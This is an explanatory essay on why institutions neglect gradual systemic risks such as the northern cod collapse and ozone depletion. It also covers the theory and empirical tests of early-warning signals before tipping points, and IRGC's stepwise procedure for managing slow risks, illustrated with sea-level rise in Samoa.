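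Scientists' most instructive error was to use the offshore fleet's catch rate as a sign of how many cod there were. As the stock shrank, the remaining fish gathered in smaller and smaller areas. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million tonnes of cod are spread over 100,000 square kilometres, or 10 tonnes per square kilometre. If only 200,000 tonnes remain, crowded into 20,000 square kilometres, the density is still 10 tonnes per square kilometre. A boat that finds them catches as much per day as before, and a boat with better equipment catches more, so the catch rate can rise while four fifths of the fish disappear.

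Some inshore fishers and scientists warned that the assessments were too optimistic. The fishing industry, especially the offshore fleet, disagreed and argued that the quotas were too low because the surveys had sampled areas with few fish. The objection was reasonable in principle, since cod swim in schools that a survey can easily miss. The optimistic forecasts had also encouraged companies to build more fishing capacity than the stock could support, so more boats and loans now depended on high quotas.

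By about two years before the cod fishery collapsed, scientists had become confident that they had severely overestimated the stock, so government managers could no longer use uncertainty as an excuse. The scientists recommended a much lower catch, but the managers listened to the offshore fleet and set a quota twice as high as advised. Many towns in Newfoundland depended almost entirely on cod, and the government feared the political consequences of a drastic cut. In 1992 it had to close the fishery completely, which hurt those towns far more than an earlier cut would have. Apart from limited and experimental fishing, the closure lasted until 2024.

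The case strongly supports the trial-and-error mechanism, because good catches kept rewarding the fleet until almost no fish were left. Silos played a smaller part. Scientists relied on data from the offshore fleet and gave too little weight to inshore fishers' observations.

This case gives much less support to the other mechanisms. People already knew that fishing reduces fish stocks. Past disasters were easy to find, since the Californian sardine, Atlantic herring and Peruvian anchovy fisheries had all collapsed within living memory. Canada had controlled most of the stock since extending its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles in 1977, so responsibility was fairly concentrated. Individual fishers still gained by catching as much as they could, but quotas are meant to prevent that, and the government chose to set them too high.

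The decision that followed the scientists' warning has a simpler explanation. Cutting the quota would have hurt a small, well-organised group at once, while the benefits would have come later and gone partly to people who did not yet fish. IRGC's paper on emerging risks observes that concentrated economic interests often oppose early preventive measures, but the 2018 list of mechanisms leaves this out, which is a serious gap. Every mechanism on that list involves error or a failure of coordination, but a government can neglect a hazard without either if the people prevention would hurt have more influence than the people it would help.

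### What voters reward

Voters may share the blame for neglect of gradual hazards, because politicians answer to them. Democratic Audit's *The tyranny of the short-term* (2015) argues that most voters accept a sacrifice only if it benefits someone close to them in space or time, ideally within five years. Its examples include inaction on global warming and antibiotic resistance. These examples fit the argument but don't test it, because governments may have ignored both problems for other reasons, such as pressure from industry.

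In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county-level results of American presidential elections with federal spending in each county on disaster relief and disaster preparedness. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief, but not on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about 15 dollars of future damage. A president who wants votes therefore has a reason to underspend on preparedness, even though it is more useful than relief.

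These voters need not be selfish or stupid. They know who sent them a cheque after a flood, but may never learn that a levee kept their house dry. Spending before Hurricane Katrina fits this pattern. According to IRGC, staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency ranked a flooded New Orleans among the most critical disasters the country could face, yet the agency needed five years to find money for a partial simulation of such a flood. The money did not cover an evacuation exercise.

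Healy and Malhotra studied sudden disasters, so their result applies to gradual hazards only by analogy. The problem is probably worse for gradual hazards. After a hurricane, voters know that hurricanes happen and may ask whether the levees are ready for the next one, but they get no such reminder from a slowly shrinking fish stock. Short-sighted voters can make neglect worse, but institutions also neglect gradual hazards without pressure from voters, as the Soviet government did with the Aral Sea and companies did with asbestos.

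### The case for waiting

Governments that do nothing about a possible hazard are sometimes right. In the 1970s, three studies linked the sweetener saccharin to bladder cancer in rats fed large amounts of it. Canada banned it as a food additive, and the United States required a warning label. IRGC reports that none of the extensive later research supported the theory that saccharin causes cancer in humans. People can also die because of a false alarm. After a 1998 article in *The Lancet* speculated that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. By 2008, enough children lacked protection for measles to spread continuously again.

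Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Fisher and Sandberg point out that this can lead to a paradox, because the principle may stop risky research that offers the only way to solve a problem. They also discuss a version by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, under which regulators should pay special attention to catastrophic worst cases even when nobody can estimate their probability. Sunstein admits that this version is "lamentably vague", because it does not specify how much evidence should trigger action or how much weight costs should have.

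Whether a government should wait for more evidence about a hazard depends largely on what happens in the meantime. Suppose prevention costs 10 million euros today, there is a one-in-five chance that the hazard is real, and a study will settle the question in a year. Acting now costs 10 million either way, whereas waiting costs money only if the hazard is real. For a gradual harm without a tipping point, late action might cost 15 million, including the year's damage. Waiting then costs 3 million on average and is the better choice. But if the system would pass a tipping point during that year and cause losses of 100 million, waiting costs 20 million on average, so acting now is better. The two choices have the same average cost when being late would cost 50 million.

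Hysteresis therefore weakens the case for waiting but does not remove it. A government rarely knows how close the tipping point is, so it can't simply calculate whether to wait. Waiting is useful only if someone uses the time to find out more. Canada used the time, and by about 1990 its scientists had an answer. Uncertainty might have justified high quotas in the early 1980s, but after that it could not justify a quota twice the recommended size.

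Hindsight can make institutions look more negligent than they were. If officials ignore 100 warnings and 10 prove true, a historian who studies the 10 resulting disasters will find an ignored warning before each one. The historian may conclude that officials should always listen, because the study leaves out the 90 false warnings. IRGC concedes that it is easy to criticise managers after a risk has emerged, however competent their decisions were at the time. The same caution applies to the cod case. Several scientists later concluded that nobody could have foreseen the collapse earlier with the data and knowledge then available. If they are right, the high quotas of the mid-1980s were mistakes rather than neglect.

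The objection applies only partly to IRGC, because its catalogue includes false alarms, such as saccharin, and successes, such as the herring. But IRGC chose these cases to illustrate the deficits, and it never counted how often officials ignore true warnings or act on false ones. Its cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is or whether governments on the whole react too little or too much. The best cases are those where one can judge a decision by the information available at the time, as with the last cod quotas and the capelin quota for 1986.

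### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 international treaty, is the most important counterexample to the idea that institutions neglect gradual hazards. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that drift up into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. By IRGC's account of why institutions neglect such hazards, governments should have failed to act. Nobody could see or smell the damage, and the worst thinning was over Antarctica, far from the rich northern countries that emitted most of the gases. Every country shared the ozone layer, so each could hope that the others would pay to protect it.

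Institutions were slow to recognize the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer, which IRGC notes went unobserved for more than 40 years after the chemicals came into wide use. But scientists identified the danger in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later. IRGC adds that monitoring of emissions and ozone loss began soon after the discovery and has continued since, with promising results.

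Several conditions made the Montreal Protocol easier to agree on. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which gave the public something to picture. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some expected to profit from selling substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which made free riding less attractive. IRGC recommends this kind of solution because it changes countries' incentives instead of asking them to be less selfish.

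The treaty shows that delay, distance and shared ownership do not make neglect inevitable. It also suggests that the cost of action, and who bears it, matters more than IRGC's mechanisms imply. The northern cod was in some ways the easier problem, because one government controlled most of the stock and everyone understood the cause. But a large cut in the cod quota meant unemployment in towns that had little other work, whereas manufacturers could replace CFCs without giving up refrigerators.

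## Early warning: what can be detected, and when

Experts foresaw the damage to the ozone layer and the Aral Sea fishery because they understood the causes. IRGC wanted organisations to notice slow risks even when nobody understands them that well, and it recommended looking for two kinds of evidence. A *weak signal* is an early, ambiguous observation that may point to a coming change, such as an odd laboratory result or a new habit among teenagers. It can concern almost anything, but someone has to judge what it means. A *statistical early-warning signal* is a measurable pattern in data, such as slower recovery from small shocks, that can precede a regime shift. These signals have a mathematical theory behind them, but they require long records, and the theory covers only some kinds of change.

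### Horizon scanning

Organisations look for weak signals through horizon scanning, a systematic search for developments that might upset their assumptions. IRGC's 2018 guidelines recommend it for systemic risks because it combines social, economic, political, technological and environmental news, which specialists usually follow separately, and because it covers a long enough period to catch slow changes. It also turns up more possible threats than anyone can study, so IRGC advises organisations to filter them by exposure, possible damage, likelihood and how soon they could occur. A slow risk can easily be filtered out at this stage because its likelihood is unknown and it seems to leave plenty of time.

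IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) lists what an organisation needs to make scanning work: skilled staff and money, varied sources, sound methods for collecting and ranking data, reliable data, a way to get the findings to decision-makers, and decision-makers who are willing and able to act on faint signals. Kodak seems to have lacked mainly the last of these. According to the guidelines, Kodak's engineers had developed digital technology as early as the 1970s, and people inside the company raised the alarm more than once. But film was so profitable that managers saw no need to risk money on new products, and Kodak went bankrupt in 2012.

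IRGC's other example of unwillingness is less convincing. In January 2018, Cape Town expected to become the first major city to run out of water. IRGC wrote that years of warnings and months of data on the shrinking supply had produced few formal measures, and that residents had not substantially cut their use. But residents later saved a great deal of water, winter rain refilled the reservoirs, and the city did not run out.

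IRGC suggests distinguishing real signals from noise by looking for several that point the same way. This helps only if the signals are independent, because ten news reports based on one press release are no better evidence than one. IRGC also thinks that weak signals are more useful for emerging risks than for systemic ones, for which an organisation should first invest in facts and models.

### A fishery on the way to collapse

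The statistical signals come from the study of such models. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, argued that very different systems, from lakes to brains, behave alike as they approach a tipping point. Most later work starts from this review. One of its illustrations is a model of a harvested population, which it takes from a 1977 paper by Robert May. For a fish stock *x* under fishing pressure *h*, the model is

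d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*/10) − *h* *x*²/(1 + *x*²)

The first term is the stock's natural growth, which stops when the stock reaches 10, the most its habitat can hold. The second term is the catch. When fish are plentiful, *x*²/(1 + *x*²) is close to 1, so the fleet takes nearly *h* per unit of time. When fish are very scarce, the boats can hardly find any, so the catch drops steeply.

The amplifying feedback arises between these extremes. Suppose *h* is 2.6. At a stock of 5, growth adds 2.5 per unit of time and the fleet takes 2.5, so the stock doesn't change. At a stock of 3, growth falls to 2.1 but the fleet takes 2.34. The stock therefore shrinks further, and as it shrinks, the gap between catch and growth widens for a while.

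To find how quickly the stock recovers from a small disturbance, one takes the slope of the right-hand side of the equation at the resting point:

1 − *x*/5 − 2*hx*/(1 + *x*²)²

When *h* is 2.6 and *x* is 5, the slope is 1 − 1 − 26/676, or about −0.038. The recovery time is 1 divided by the size of the slope, or 26 units. In that time, a small gap between the stock and its resting point shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original size.

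| Pressure *h* | Stock | Catch | Ridge | Recovery time | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 0.99 | none | 1.3 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 1.96 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.43 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 0.83 | 3.1 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 2.50 | 4.6 | 26 | 0.96 | 13.5 |

The "ridge" is the stock level below which the fish decline to the lower regime on their own, like the ridge between the two cups. When *h* is 1, there is only one cup, so there is no ridge.

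A manager who watches only the stock and the catch has little reason to worry. The catch rises to 2.5, the most this population can sustain, while the stock falls to 5, half its natural maximum. Many fisheries aim for that level, and it would be safe without the amplifying feedback. Recovery time is more informative because it grows without limit as any tipping point of this type approaches. Between pressures of 2.5 and 2.6, the stock falls by only a seventh, but the recovery time rises fivefold.

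But most of that rise comes late. At a pressure of 2, more than three quarters of the way to collapse, the recovery time has risen only from 1.3 to 2.1. In a real fishery with imperfect surveys, these two numbers would be hard to tell apart.

At a pressure of about 2.60, the upper stable state disappears. The stock falls to about 0.4 and the catch drops from 2.5 to 0.42. Just before the collapse, a small cut in pressure would have kept the stock near 5. Afterwards, pressure has to fall below about 1.79, a cut of nearly a third, before the stock can recover. If the fleet cuts pressure only to 1.8, the collapsed stock stays at 1.0 and yields 0.9 per unit of time, whereas a stock that had never collapsed would stand at 7.7 and yield 1.77 under the same pressure.

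### Signals in the data

Nobody can disturb a whole ocean and time how long it takes to recover. But weather, disease and chance disturb real systems constantly, and slow recovery leaves traces in their ordinary fluctuations. Scheffer and colleagues derive these traces from a simple rule. Let *y* be the gap between the system and its resting point. Each new gap is what remains of the old one plus a random shock:

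new *y* = *α* × old *y* + shock

If *T* is the recovery time and one shock arrives per unit of time, the fraction of a shock that remains after one unit is *α* = e^(−1/*T*). This fraction is also the *autocorrelation*, which measures how closely each observation resembles the one before. The *variance*, which measures how widely a quantity fluctuates, equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − *α*². When recovery slows, both rise because less of each shock has faded by the time the next one arrives.

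The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to the fishery, with the variance of the shocks set to 1 in an arbitrary small unit. Autocorrelation doubles from the first row to the last, and variance rises about tenfold. The formulas hold only for small fluctuations, and close to the tipping point even small shocks can be too large. At a pressure of 2.6, the stock is only 0.44 above the ridge, and shocks of 0.12, just over 2 per cent of the stock, would produce typical swings of that size. The stock would then probably collapse before pressure reached 2.6. This is why Scheffer and colleagues say that the moment of a transition remains hard to predict even when the trend is clear.

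Once two cups exist, strong shocks can also push a system back and forth between them, which is called *flickering*. According to Scheffer and colleagues, the climate flickered between cold and warm before the Younger Dryas cold period ended about 11,700 years ago. Another signal is *skewness*, or lopsided fluctuations. The fish stock returns more slowly from the side nearer the ridge, so it spends more time there.

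Some signals appear in space instead of time. As a dry region comes close to losing all its plants, models predict that its vegetation will change from a maze-like pattern to isolated spots. This *spatial clustering* may be visible in a single aerial photograph, without decades of measurements. Neighbouring places generally become more alike before a shift, but Scheffer and colleagues list exceptions and conclude that no spatial pattern fits every system. IRGC likewise reports a case of desertification in which slowing down did not reveal a known regime shift and grass cover was a better guide.

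IRGC found signals from the power spectrum, which separates slow fluctuations from fast ones, the most promising. Near a tipping point, the slow fluctuations should grow relative to the fast ones. The 2018 guidelines cite research suggesting that this change can appear early enough for people to prevent a shift, and recommend testing the signal in more kinds of systems.

### Tests on living systems

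The theory works well in the laboratory. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012) describes an experiment on many identical populations of baker's yeast. The experimenters located the tipping point, then showed that fluctuations became larger and lasted longer as the populations approached it. *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010) argues that extinction caused by a worsening environment is predictable because the population first becomes slower to recover from disturbances. In the accompanying experiment, water flea populations showed the signals as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before reaching the tipping point.

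The best success outside the laboratory comes from a lake in Wisconsin, where ecologists gradually added predatory fish over three years and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reports that variance and autocorrelation rose in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. But the food web had already begun to reorganise by then, so the signals may not have come in time to stop the change. The ecologists also knew which lake to watch because they were altering it themselves.

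Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, including the freezing of Antarctica about 34 million years ago. Autocorrelation rose before all eight. But the analysis included only known transitions, so it could not show how often autocorrelation rises without one. Lenton (2011) noted that critics doubted whether the proposed climate signals were statistically robust.

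A fairer test includes systems that did not shift. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used plankton records from nine lakes, including Lake Zurich, Windermere and Lake Kinneret in Israel. They first asked whether each lake's plant and animal plankton had gone through a critical transition. They counted a change only if it was sudden both over time and in response to the environment, with two separate states and signs of hysteresis. Only four of the 18 plankton groups met these conditions. Lake Mendota in Wisconsin did not, although earlier research had reported a regime shift there.

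O'Brien and colleagues then tested the signals on 44 series of measurements that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. They cleaned the data using the methods that gave the most correct predictions for the lakes that shifted, which favoured the signals, but most signals still did no better than chance. Methods that combined several species did slightly better than those that followed one, and a machine-learning model trained to recognise tipping points did poorly. The records were short, with a median of 17 years, but few lake managers have longer ones.

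Even a much better signal would produce many false alarms, because most systems are not about to shift. If a signal caught 80 per cent of the 44 series that led to a transition and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the other 242, it would give about 35 correct alarms and 48 false ones.

In another test, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) studied ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy infestations of parasitic mites and eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five nearly free of mites. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Bees keep their hive near 35 °C in summer, and a weakening colony might fail to do so.

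Each indicator's score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen collapsed hive showed a stronger signal than a randomly chosen surviving hive. A perfect indicator scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Power spectrum | not tested | 0.50 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

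Variance and autocorrelation rose in many of the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives. The power spectrum, the indicator IRGC had the most hope for, did exactly as well as guessing. Proverbio and colleagues explain that slow fluctuations already dominated the temperature records, which left little room for a further shift towards them. The falling average did best, but with only ten hives, even its score of 0.66 is weak evidence.

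The same researchers simulated a colony in which the death rate of foraging bees slowly rises. With one year of data, they found no reliable signal, however often they measured. In a simulated record of more than 27 years, the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days, but mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

The average did better than the theory's own signals, although the fishery model suggests that the level reveals less than the recovery time. The results probably differ because the two systems fail in different ways. In the bee models, the colony shrinks smoothly to nothing as deaths increase, so its size is a direct sign of trouble, whereas the fish stock is still large when it collapses. An organisation therefore has to know something about how its system could fail before it can decide what to measure.

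### Slowing down without a collapse, and collapse without slowing down

A system that recovers more slowly from disturbances is not necessarily heading for a sudden collapse. The population whose members can breed without searching for a partner also slows down, but it declines to extinction without any jump. Its recovery time is 1/(*b* − *d*), where *b* is the birth rate and *d* the death rate. With *d* at 1, the recovery time rises from 0.25 to 1 as *b* falls from 5 to 2, and it grows without limit as *b* approaches 1. A manager can still take the slowing as a sign of danger, but cannot tell from it whether late action will face hysteresis, which is why IRGC treats tipping points as a special problem.

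Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes call the early-warning signals necessary but not sufficient for an approaching transition. They are right that the signals are not sufficient, but "necessary" is too strong, because their review describes several kinds of transition that happen without slowing down.

The simplest case is a sudden shock. At a pressure of 2.5, the fish stock is at 5.8 and the ridge is at 3.7. A disease that kills 40 per cent of the fish would push the stock past the ridge, and the earlier fluctuations would give no sign that the disease was coming. A long recovery time would at best suggest that the stock had become easier to tip. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a review of the mathematics, treats such shifts separately from those in which a slow change removes the cup, because only the second kind reliably produces slowing down.

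Signals also fail when conditions change too fast. The theory assumes that pressure grows slowly enough for the system to stay near its steady state (Global Tipping Points, *Theory of critical slowing down*, 2023). If fishing pressure rises by 0.01 per unit of time, it goes from 2.5 to the tipping point in about ten units. The recovery time at 2.5 is already 5.2, so the stock has time for barely two recoveries, too few to measure a trend. If pressure rose a hundred times more slowly, there would be about 1,000 units of data. Some systems can tip just because pressure rises too fast, at a level that would have been harmless if reached gradually.

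This matters for the climate because greenhouse gases have built up over decades, but ice sheets and deep ocean currents can take centuries to adjust. Present warming may be too fast for the theory to apply to the slowest parts of the climate, even though they slowed down before past natural shifts.

Some systems recover faster from disturbances before a shift. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which the system can be pictured as a ball in a cup, and a slow change narrows the cup without making it shallower. The ball then rolls back more quickly after each nudge, and variance and autocorrelation fall. Anyone watching for slower recovery would conclude that the system had become safer.

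The fishery model follows a single variable, but an economy or a climate has many, which complicates early warning. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) examines three simple systems with several variables and finds that the usual signals may appear only very close to the tipping point, even when the underlying mechanism is the same as in the single-variable case. Systems also affect one another. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) models a pair in which the first can tip the second, and describes cases where the first gives a warning but the second does not. An organisation that watches only its own sector may therefore miss the warning of a failure that spreads from a neighbouring one.

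### Warnings that come too late

Fisher was more hopeful in 2011, when he promised in a book's subtitle to show how to use science to read the early-warning signs of disaster. By January 2013, he trusted resilience more than prediction. In 2018, he wrote that the signs had usually become obvious only when it was too late to act.

Fisher's example is the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. An indicator called information dissipation length had risen beforehand. It measures roughly how far through a network a change in one part has a traceable influence, so a greater length suggests that trouble in one place could spread widely. But the study Fisher cites appeared in 2013, and he says the rise was clear only in retrospect.

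Nobody used the indicator in time, but this does not show that doing so was impossible. Much of the delay occurred because the method had not been published. A more serious doubt is whether the indicator would work again. Researchers looking back at a single crisis can choose among many indicators, ways of filtering the data and alarm thresholds, and some combination will probably fit. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* warns that signals chosen this way can match past tipping points accurately and still miss future ones or give false alarms. The Lehman indicator would have to predict a later crisis, with its threshold fixed in advance, before a regulator could rely on it.

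IRGC was also sceptical of statistical warning signals. Its 2018 guidelines say that these signals cannot predict when a regime shift will happen because they only "kick in" once the shift begins to unfold. Large changes in the signals often come when the shift is already unstoppable. In some systems, the feedbacks respond so slowly that the system is committed to a shift before anyone can measure one. IRGC adds that a missed warning gives managers an illusion of control, while a false alarm may lead them to intervene in a way that causes the shift they feared.

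IRGC's caveat goes too far as a description of the theory, though it is much more accurate about practice. Scheffer and colleagues say that slowing down typically starts far from the tipping point. In the fishery model, the recovery time has quadrupled by a pressure of 2.5, when the stock is still in its upper cup and a modest cut in pressure would keep it there. In practice, though, someone has to collect enough data to distinguish the trend from chance, and the bee and lake cases suggest that this often takes longer than the time left before the system tips.

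A system can pass its tipping point years before it collapses. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) states that coral reefs have already passed theirs and may functionally collapse within a decade. A government that waited for the collapse before acting would be years too late to prevent it.

### When people act on a signal

In markets, a signal can stop working because people know about it. Scheffer and colleagues note that once someone discovers a predictable pattern in finance, traders exploit it until it disappears. Suppose price swings became more persistent in the month before each crash. Traders who knew this would sell as soon as persistence rose. Their selling could bring the crash forward to that day, leaving no time to prepare, or change the price swings so much that the pattern no longer appeared. Fisher gives the same reason for thinking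 that slowing down is of little use in financial markets.

Markets have not shown a consistent pattern before abrupt changes. Scheffer and colleagues report that volatility rises before some, but that a calm period precedes others. If both a rise and a fall in volatility can count as a warning, a regulator learns little from either.

Forecasts don't affect how yeast cells and plankton behave, so their warning signals last. But a forecast can change how people treat an ecosystem they depend on. For example, a fleet that expects a fishery to close may fish harder while it can. Managers can also weaken a signal without meaning to. If a central bank calms every small disturbance in a market, it removes the fluctuations that would show how well the market recovers by itself.

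A warning can also look like a false alarm when people act on it successfully. If a fishery manager notices slow recovery at a pressure of 2.5 and cuts the quota, the stock does not collapse. Cape Town's forecast of Day Zero did not come true partly because people believed it and acted on it. Counting false alarms accurately therefore requires cases in which nobody responded, and these are hard to find for the risks people care about most.

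### Watching the pressure instead

For social systems, it may be more practical to track the slow variable. The Cascade Institute (2025), in a report on global systems written for the financial industry, separates long-term stresses from the events that trigger a crisis. It considers the triggers largely random but says researchers can track and model the stresses. In the fishery, this would mean measuring the fishing pressure, *h*, instead of searching the stock's fluctuations for warning signs. Pressure is often easier to measure because a ministry can count boats more easily than fish.

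Measuring pressure, however, gives little warning without knowledge of the threshold. A reading of 2.5 is alarming only to someone who knows that the stock collapses at 2.60. Scheffer and colleagues point out that researchers can learn such thresholds where they can observe many similar transitions, as in lakes. Researchers have no such series for the global climate, or for a national economy or political system, where each case differs from the last. In practice, statistical signals also require knowledge of how the system works, although they were attractive because they seemed to avoid this problem.

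How reliable a warning has to be depends on what people will do in response. The Global Challenges Foundation wants institutions to act on early warnings without waiting for certainty, which is reasonable when responding to a false alarm would do little harm. Proverbio and colleagues think even a modestly accurate alert could help a beekeeper take preventive action if it came a month early. Acting on a false alarm about the northern cod would have put thousands of people out of work, so the Canadian government had good reason to demand stronger evidence, which its own scientists eventually supplied.

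## Managing a slow risk: procedure, resilience and rules built for revision

IRGC wanted organisations to manage slow risks without depending on warnings, which may come too late or not at all. It recommended a procedure for deciding what to do and strongly favoured *resilience*, the capacity of a system to absorb shocks, adapt and keep its essential functions. IRGC favoured resilience partly because it believed collapses are largely inevitable, but resilience is also useful to people who think collapses are only possible.

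### From five steps to seven

The framework on the web page *Risk Science*, which probably comes from Fisher's 2013 note, has five steps. A government first scans the horizon and imagines "alternative worlds", based on likely changes in resources, environment, population and geopolitics. It then characterises each risk by asking how it interacts with others, where the boundaries of the system lie, and who would suffer or benefit from a critical transition. Next, it models how the risk could evolve and what would happen to different sectors at a tipping point. Fourth, it weighs the risk against other problems and decides whether to act and at what stage. Finally, it develops options for managing the risk.

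The last two steps seem to be in the wrong order, because a government can't judge whether prevention is worthwhile before it knows what prevention would cost. In 2018, IRGC put developing options before choosing one. Its seven steps are to explore the system, develop scenarios, set goals and a tolerable level of risk, develop strategies with others, deal with unexpected barriers, choose and carry out a strategy, and monitor the results.

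The 2018 guidelines include a study of sea-level rise in Samoa by the climate-risk researcher David Bresch. Bresch used a different method, but his figures fit the seven steps well enough to illustrate them.

The government would start by deciding what to include in the system. IRGC warns that any boundary is artificial and affects which risks people notice. If Samoa's officials looked only at the shoreline, they would miss the planning rules that determine how much people build there. Bresch estimated that storm surges cost Samoa 25 million US dollars in an average year, and that this would rise to 77 million by 2030. Climate change accounted for 30 million of the increase under a pessimistic scenario, and economic growth for the other 22 million. More than two fifths of the added risk therefore came from having more property in exposed places, which a planning ministry can influence far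 more easily than sea level.

For the second step, IRGC recommends stories, including unlikely ones, about how one event could lead to another, and compares them to regulators' stress tests of banks. In Samoa, for example, a reef might die and stop breaking the waves, or salt water might ruin the wells. Bresch instead calculated average losses from the probabilities of storms of different sizes. This conflicts with IRGC's statement, at the start of the same guidelines, that traditional probabilistic methods do not work for risks in complex adaptive systems. Such methods suit storm damage, because the height of the water largely determines the harm. But they could miss a threshold in the society itself. For example, if so many families left a village that its school and shop closed, more families would leave.

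The government then has to decide how much loss it can accept. Bresch assumed that Samoa could bear a loss of 5 per cent of its yearly economic output. A storm surge with a 1-in-250 chance of occurring in any year would cost 34 per cent, and the chance of at least one such surge in 50 years is about 18 per cent.

In the fourth step, officials and residents would look for measures. Bresch's list included mangroves, reef restoration, sea walls, houses on stilts, sandbags and the relocation of exposed buildings. Measures that cost less than the damage they prevented could avert 44 per cent of the expected losses in 2030. They would also reduce the loss from the 250-year surge from 34 to 16 per cent of output, still 11 percentage points more than the country could bear. Insurance could cover that whole gap for 7 million dollars a year, whereas further physical measures would cover only half of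 it for 23 million. Insurance is clearly the better buy for financial losses, but it can't undo drownings or restore fresh water to wells.

The fifth step is to find barriers to the strategy. Relocation in Samoa would face an obvious barrier, because extended families hold about four fifths of the land under customary law and the constitution restricts its sale. The barriers IRGC lists, such as biased incentives and industry influence over regulators, are common enough to anticipate, although IRGC calls them "unanticipated". The step has a clearer use in an emergency, when an organisation facing an immediate shock can start here and postpone the exploration and scenarios.

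The government would then choose a strategy, preferably one that performs acceptably in several scenarios rather than perfectly in one. IRGC advises trying a strategy on a small scale first, as Massachusetts did with its health-insurance exchange before the United States adopted exchanges nationally. Samoa could replant mangroves along one stretch of coast and see how they fare over a few storm seasons.

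Finally, someone has to monitor the sea and revise the plan. A useful plan includes the measurement that will trigger the next action, set early enough to allow for building time. Suppose a sea wall is adequate until the sea has risen 40 centimetres, and a replacement takes 15 years to build. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, work has to start at 32.5 centimetres. If the rate doubles, work has to start at 25 centimetres, and officials who watched only the level could begin seven years late.

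A "navigator" coordinates all this. On a ship, the navigator tracks the position and plans the route, but the captain gives the orders. In an organisation, IRGC wants the navigator to bring in outside knowledge, explain the science to managers, get departments to talk to each other and make sure somebody is responsible for the systemic risk. A large organisation may also need a separate process manager, who applies established procedures while the navigator builds new abilities.

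IRGC lets organisations reorder, repeat or skip steps. This makes the procedure practical, since real planning rarely follows a fixed order, but also hard to test. Critics can blame an organisation's failure on not repeating a step, and almost any sensible planning that succeeds will look like the seven steps.

### Three strategies and four interventions

IRGC describes three strategies: helping a system organise itself, intervening early, and preparing for disruption. The procedure does not determine which one an organisation should choose. An organisation can combine them, or switch between them as a regime shift seems to get closer.

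IRGC takes the idea of self-organisation from Dirk Helbing, a physicist who studies social systems and recommends working with a system's own tendency to settle into a stable order. On a coast, for example, mangroves trap mud and can keep pace with the sea if it does not rise too fast. If insurers charge more for houses in dangerous places, some people will build elsewhere without the government telling them to. But IRGC says that some systems cannot organise themselves without serious losses, and that the order they reach may not be the one people want. High premiums, for instance, may force poor families off a shoreline where only rich ones can afford to stay.

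Early intervention can take four forms.

| Form | Aim | When IRGC favours it | Example on a coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Make a regime shift less likely | While it is possible at an acceptable cost | Sea walls |
| Mitigation | Reduce the cause | When the cause is easy to identify and other risks interfere little | Lower greenhouse-gas emissions |
| Adaptation | Keep essential functions going in a new regime | When prevention is impossible or too costly, or the new regime will resemble the old one for as long as matters | Crops that tolerate salt |
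| Transformation | Bring about a better regime | When there is an opening for change | Moving a town inland |

IRGC notes that prevention can backfire when, for example, higher dykes make people feel safe enough to build behind them. Suppose a dyke reduces the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, and a flood would destroy property worth 1 billion euros. The average yearly loss falls from 10 million euros to 2 million. If people then build until 6 billion euros of property stands behind the dyke, the average yearly loss rises to 12 million, more than before the dyke, and a flood would do six times as much damage.

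How early prevention has to start depends on the cause. According to IRGC, reducing fishing can avert a fishery's collapse in less than a decade, but if the cause is shoreline development, restoring the shoreline takes about four decades to avert it. Officials also lose time persuading others to act. A ten-year warning might be early enough for an overfished stock but decades too late for one whose nursery grounds have been built over.

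IRGC is too pessimistic in calling mitigation "rarely suitable" for complex systemic risks. The best counterexample is in its own guidelines, which present the Montreal Protocol, a mitigation measure, as a success against a systemic risk. The atmosphere is as complex as any system IRGC discusses, but a single family of chemicals caused most of the damage. Before giving up on mitigation, an organisation should therefore ask whether one cause dominates, however complicated the system is.

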